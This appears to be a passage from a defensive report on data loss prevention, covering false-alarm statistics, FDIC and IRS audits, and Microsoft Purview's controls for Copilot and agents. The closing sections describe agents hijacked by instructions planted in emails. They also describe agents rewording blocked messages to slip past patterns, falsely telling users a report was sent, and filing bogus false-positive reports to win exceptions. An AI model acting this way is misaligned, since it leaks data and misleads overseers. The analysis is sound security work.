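An override can also cover more than the user realises. If an email matches several rules, the sender sees only the tip from the most restrictive one, to avoid a string of notices. Overriding that rule also overrides the others. Dana might justify sending the Social Security numbers and, with the same click, release an attachment that broke a rule she was never told about.

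### Why most alarms are false

Most messages are harmless, so even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 messages, 100 are leaks. A detector that catches 95 percent of the leaks and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other messages would raise 95 correct alerts and 1,998 false ones.

| | Real leaks | Harmless messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
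| Not flagged | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are real, or about 4.5 percent. In general, if a share *p* of messages are leaks, and the detector flags a share *s* of the leaks and a share *f* of the rest, then

share of alarms that are real = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Catching every leak would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 4.8 percent. Halving the false-positive rate from 2 percent to 1 percent would raise it to 8.7 percent. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in a thousand, a rate 21 times lower than 2 percent.

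The software can be worth using even if few of its alarms are real. If each false alarm takes a sender 30 seconds to deal with, all 1,998 take under 17 hours, or about 10 minutes for each leak caught. Most organisations would gladly spend that time to avoid exposing a payroll file. But this calculation holds only if senders still read the twentieth warning after nineteen false ones, which the experiments on habituation give reason to doubt.

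Like the approval rates for coding agents, the override rate wouldn't show whether people were catching the real problems. Senders who judged every alarm correctly would override 95.5 percent of them, but senders who overrode the same share at random would let about 91 of the 95 detected leaks through.

### What two US agencies recorded

Surveys about false alarms from companies that sell DLP software are weak evidence, because the companies choose whom to ask and profit from the answers. Government audits are more reliable, but their alarm counts don't show what share of alarms were false or what share users overrode.

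The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures US bank deposits. In *The FDIC's Process for Identifying and Reporting Major Information Security Incidents* (2016), its Office of Inspector General counted the events that the agency's DLP tool flagged in the six months to February 2016 and those that staff passed on for investigation.

| Type of event | Flagged | Passed on | About one in |
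|---|---|---|---|
| Copying to USB drives and discs | 389,338 | 29 | 13,400 |
| Email and web uploads | 105,678 | 59 | 1,800 |
| Open folders on the internal network | 109,162 | 3 | 36,400 |
| All | 604,178 | 91 | 6,600 |

Staff never looked at most of the other 99.98 percent, so those events can't all be counted as false alarms. One person reviewed the copying events, which averaged about 2,100 a day. Checking them all at a minute each would take roughly 36 hours of work a day, so staff checked only the USB copying of people who had recently left.

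The large volume of alerts began when the FDIC started monitoring copies to removable media in September 2015. Its chief information officer told the auditors that the volume was foreseeable because everyone knew employees routinely used USB drives. The agency also had no common standard for what counted as sensitive data, so it was hard to write good search terms.

In March 2016 the FDIC's chairman banned copying to removable media without a director's approval. By late June only 6 percent of network accounts could still do it. The ban was a way to reduce alarms by changing how people worked rather than by improving the detector. It presumably also took away a convenient way for some employees to do legitimate work, but the audit doesn't measure that.

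The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, had more trouble with the detector itself. Early rules could confuse Social Security numbers with long-form ZIP codes because both have nine digits, according to *The First Phase of the Data Loss Prevention Solution Is Working* (2019), an audit by TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax. The IRS added exclusion rules that let through data it had found to cause false alarms.

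An exclusion can make a rule miss sensitive data. For example, a rule that ignored everything written like a nine-digit ZIP code would also ignore a Social Security number typed with a single hyphen after the fifth digit.

When the IRS software blocked an email, the employee received an explanation and a person reviewed the message. TIGTA found that the email checks generally worked and that staff resolved the flagged incidents correctly. The IRS started the project in 2010 and planned to finish in 2012, but the system's other two main parts were still not running in 2019. By then, the IRS had spent about $1.2 million on software for them. Technical problems, poor project management and unfinished negotiations with the employees' union contributed to the delay.

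All three parts were in use by the time TIGTA published *Actions Need to Be Taken to Improve the Data Loss Prevention Solution* (2024). Together they recorded about 350,000 incidents in 2022 and 445,000 in 2023. Those figures include blocked transmissions, warnings to users and unprotected files found in storage, so they are a poor measure of how often the software interfered with anyone's work.

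### Workarounds and empty reasons

In its *Data loss prevention overview*, Microsoft describes the purpose of DLP as preventing accidental sharing, and accepts that a determined user will find another way to leak data. For instance, a user could photograph the screen or retype a file into a personal email account.

In an audit of the IRS, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) tried to get invented taxpayer data out of the agency. The data loss prevention software stopped some attempts, but others succeeded, and TIGTA concluded that a user could deliberately get around the rules. The published report blacks out the methods. TIGTA recommended stricter rules, and a government audit site still listed that recommendation as open in April 2026.

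Stricter rules may also drive honest users to workarounds. Microsoft's *Understand DLP deployment and simulation mode* warns that blocking legitimate work often leads people to avoid the controls. Microsoft gives no data to support this, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate a problem with its own product. If an employee moves a blocked file to a personal account, the organisation can no longer track it, and the DLP reports show one fewer alarm.

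Employees can misuse overrides to leak data. Microsoft's *Manage and respond to data loss prevention policy violations* describes a business that sends financial data at the end of each month. A dishonest employee could hide a leak among those emails by giving the same justification as everyone else. Microsoft still recommends collecting reasons, because users who give one take responsibility for the decision and the reasons help administrators find rules that obstruct ordinary business.

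The reasons users give for an override are useful only if somebody reads them critically. At the IRS, employees who wanted a restricted permission had to answer four questions and get approval from a manager and an executive. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration checked a sample and found that one successful applicant had given the same generic answer to all four questions. Another, asked how they would safeguard the information, had written "Data". These were requests for standing access, not overrides of a DLP warning, but they had two approvers with plenty of time to review them, which an email override usually doesn't have.

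### Rules that only watch

Purview can run a rule in simulation mode, where it records every match but blocks nothing. Microsoft's *Learn about data loss prevention simulation mode* gives the example of a credit card rule with too many false alarms. The administrator edits a copy of the rule and runs the copy in simulation while the original stays in force. If the copy does better, it replaces the original.

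A simulation lasts up to 15 days, and for email it covers only messages sent during that time. A 15-day simulation has about an even chance of missing a monthly task, such as payroll, and will nearly always miss a yearly one. Like any log-only trial, it also can't show how people would react to a block.

An organisation can avoid interrupting users by only monitoring what they do, but then it learns of a leak only afterwards. On 23 October 2015, the FDIC's tool detected that a former employee had copied about 1,200 documents with Social Security numbers and bank data to a USB drive. According to FDIC Office of Inspector General records, staff took more than four weeks to decide that this was a breach, and the agency got the drive back only on 8 December. Someone had used the drive after the employee left. The breach potentially involved about 71,000 people, banks and other entities.

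The detector worked in that case. Blocking flagged copying as it happened would have prevented the loss, but it would also have stopped the hundreds of thousands of other copying events the tool flagged.

### Misread text and over-cautious labels

DLP software and flow policies can both block a harmless message, but for different reasons.

| Cause of the false alarm | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
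| The software misreads the text | A ZIP code looks like a Social Security number | A better pattern, or a required keyword nearby |
| The software reads the text correctly, but the transfer is legitimate | An FDIC employee copies bank records for work | A narrower rule, or a different way of working |
| The label covers more than the data that mattered | An agent can't answer Priya because Marco's email is in its context | Finer labels, separate contexts or a deliberate release |

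Detection errors and correct detections of legitimate use are easy to confuse in statistics. The FDIC counted legitimate business use as a "false positive", although the tool had read the data correctly. Microsoft Purview now lets administrators separate the two. *Alert classification property for DLP alerts on Purview portal* (2025) announced categories for true, false and "benign" positives. The separate counts help administrators distinguish a poor detector, which produces many false positives, from a rule that doesn't fit the work, which produces many benign ones.

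Neither of the first two remedies helps with the third cause. The engine blocks the reply to Priya because of its label and never checks the wording, so even a perfect detector for sales figures wouldn't prevent the block. Putting the two emails in separate contexts would change the label, but it wouldn't help with the ZIP code.

Content rules and flow policies also miss different leaks. An agent that writes "her salary is a little over ninety thousand" may get past a rule that looks for payroll records. A flow label still applies to that sentence because the agent wrote it from a context that contained the payroll. But if nobody labelled the payroll as confidential, a flow policy misses the leak, whereas a content rule might still detect it.

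Combining flow labels with the detector can reduce false alarms considerably. Suppose the labels show that only 5,000 of the 100,000 messages could contain information derived from confidential data, and that those include all 100 leaks. Blocking all 5,000 would stop every leak, but also 4,900 harmless messages. Running the detector on the 5,000 instead would raise 95 true alarms and 98 false ones, so about half of the alarms would be real. This assumes that the detector still wrongly flags only 2 percent of harmless messages, which is optimistic, because messages based on confidential files look more like leaks than other messages do.

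The organisation loses its guarantee, because five leaks now get through. An attacker who controls the agent's wording can try to phrase every leak so that the detector misses it too. In effect, the organisation has let a content detector declassify data. That may be acceptable for a colleague's careless email, but it is a poor choice for an agent that reads messages from strangers.

### Extending DLP to assistants and agents

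In 2025 and 2026 Microsoft extended Purview's rules to Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office work. Microsoft describes three restrictions that an administrator can set:

- If a prompt contains a chosen type of sensitive data, Copilot doesn't respond.
- If a prompt contains such data, Copilot doesn't search the web but can still answer from the organisation's own files.
- If a file or email carries a chosen sensitivity label, Copilot leaves its content out of the answer, though the item may still appear among the citations.

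The web search restriction disrupts the user's work least, because it blocks the outgoing flow and lets the rest of the task continue. Refusing the whole prompt also prevents uses in which the data would never have left the company. Microsoft scheduled the general release of this stricter check for March and April 2026. Microsoft's default Copilot policy starts in simulation mode, so at first it only logs what it finds.

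On 1 December, Hoitingh (2026) reported in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* that the software did not yet scan files attached to prompts, although Microsoft had announced a preview. Copilot would refuse Dana's prompt if she typed in the six numbers, but not if she uploaded them in a spreadsheet.

*Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a preview setting that resembles an integrity rule. It keeps external or untrusted emails out of the material Copilot uses for its answers, and it is off by default. Switching it on should protect Copilot from instructions planted in a stranger's email, but Copilot could then no longer help with Acme's invoice, whether it was genuine or forged.

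Organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, Microsoft's platform for managing them, by November, according to Microsoft (2026). A new employee usually falls under existing DLP rules by belonging to a group. Microsoft's *Understand how agents change your data security posture* warns that a new agent acting under its own identity doesn't, so an administrator has to add it to each rule. Until then, the agent's messages don't appear in the DLP reports, so a report that shows no problems may only mean that those messages aren't being checked.

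A DLP rule can block or log a message from these agents, but it shows no policy tip and offers no override. Microsoft adds that the agent isn't notified when a rule blocks it. The agent could therefore tell its user that it has sent a report that never arrived, and continue with steps that depend on it. The agent's owner has to learn of the block from alerts. Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific data protection controls* describes a similar silent failure when an agent lacks permission to open an encrypted file.

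Refusing an agent's action without informing the agent makes its tasks harder to complete. Kravchenko and colleagues' agent completed far fewer office tasks when refusals came without a recovery plan, even though it was informed of the refusals.

Agent 365 also lacks the defining step of flow control, because content that an agent creates does not inherit the sensitivity labels of its sources. If the agent summarises a file marked "Highly Confidential", the summary has no label, and a rule that looks for the label won't stop it. Label creep can't occur, because labels don't follow the data. The organisation has to rely on a content rule to recognise what the summary says, and such rules can raise false alarms and miss paraphrases.

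### Why an agent is not another employee

Much of the routine used in data loss prevention should carry over to flow policies for agents. An organisation can start in log-only mode, correct the rules that would have blocked wanted work, and then enforce them for one team at a time. It can reserve hard blocks for the few flows that nobody should ever approve. It can also record why people override a rule and look for recurring reasons, since fifty similar overrides a week suggest that the rule is faulty.

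But agents send more messages. Suppose they add 900,000 harmless messages to the 100,000 in the earlier example, and no new leaks. The same detector would raise 18,000 more false alarms, and the share of alarms that are real would fall from 4.5 to about 0.5 percent. An organisation that could barely review its employees' alarms would soon be in the FDIC's position.

Agents can also reword a blocked message many times a minute, which can get it past a fixed pattern but has no effect on a flow label. Once an agent finds a form that the pattern misses, such as digits spelled out as words, it can use that form every time.

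Written justifications have to come from the user, because they lose much of their value if the agent supplies them. A person who types a false reason does so under their own name and may have to explain it to a manager. An agent faces no such risk, and a hijacked agent may be passing on the attacker's argument. An agent would also write better than the IRS applicant who answered "Data", so a reviewer could no longer spot the weakest requests by their empty wording.

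False-positive reports need the same care, because administrators use them to decide which matches to exclude in future. If an agent could file them, an attacker could make it report a series of blocked leaks as false positives, and a busy administrator might then write an exception that lets the next leak through.
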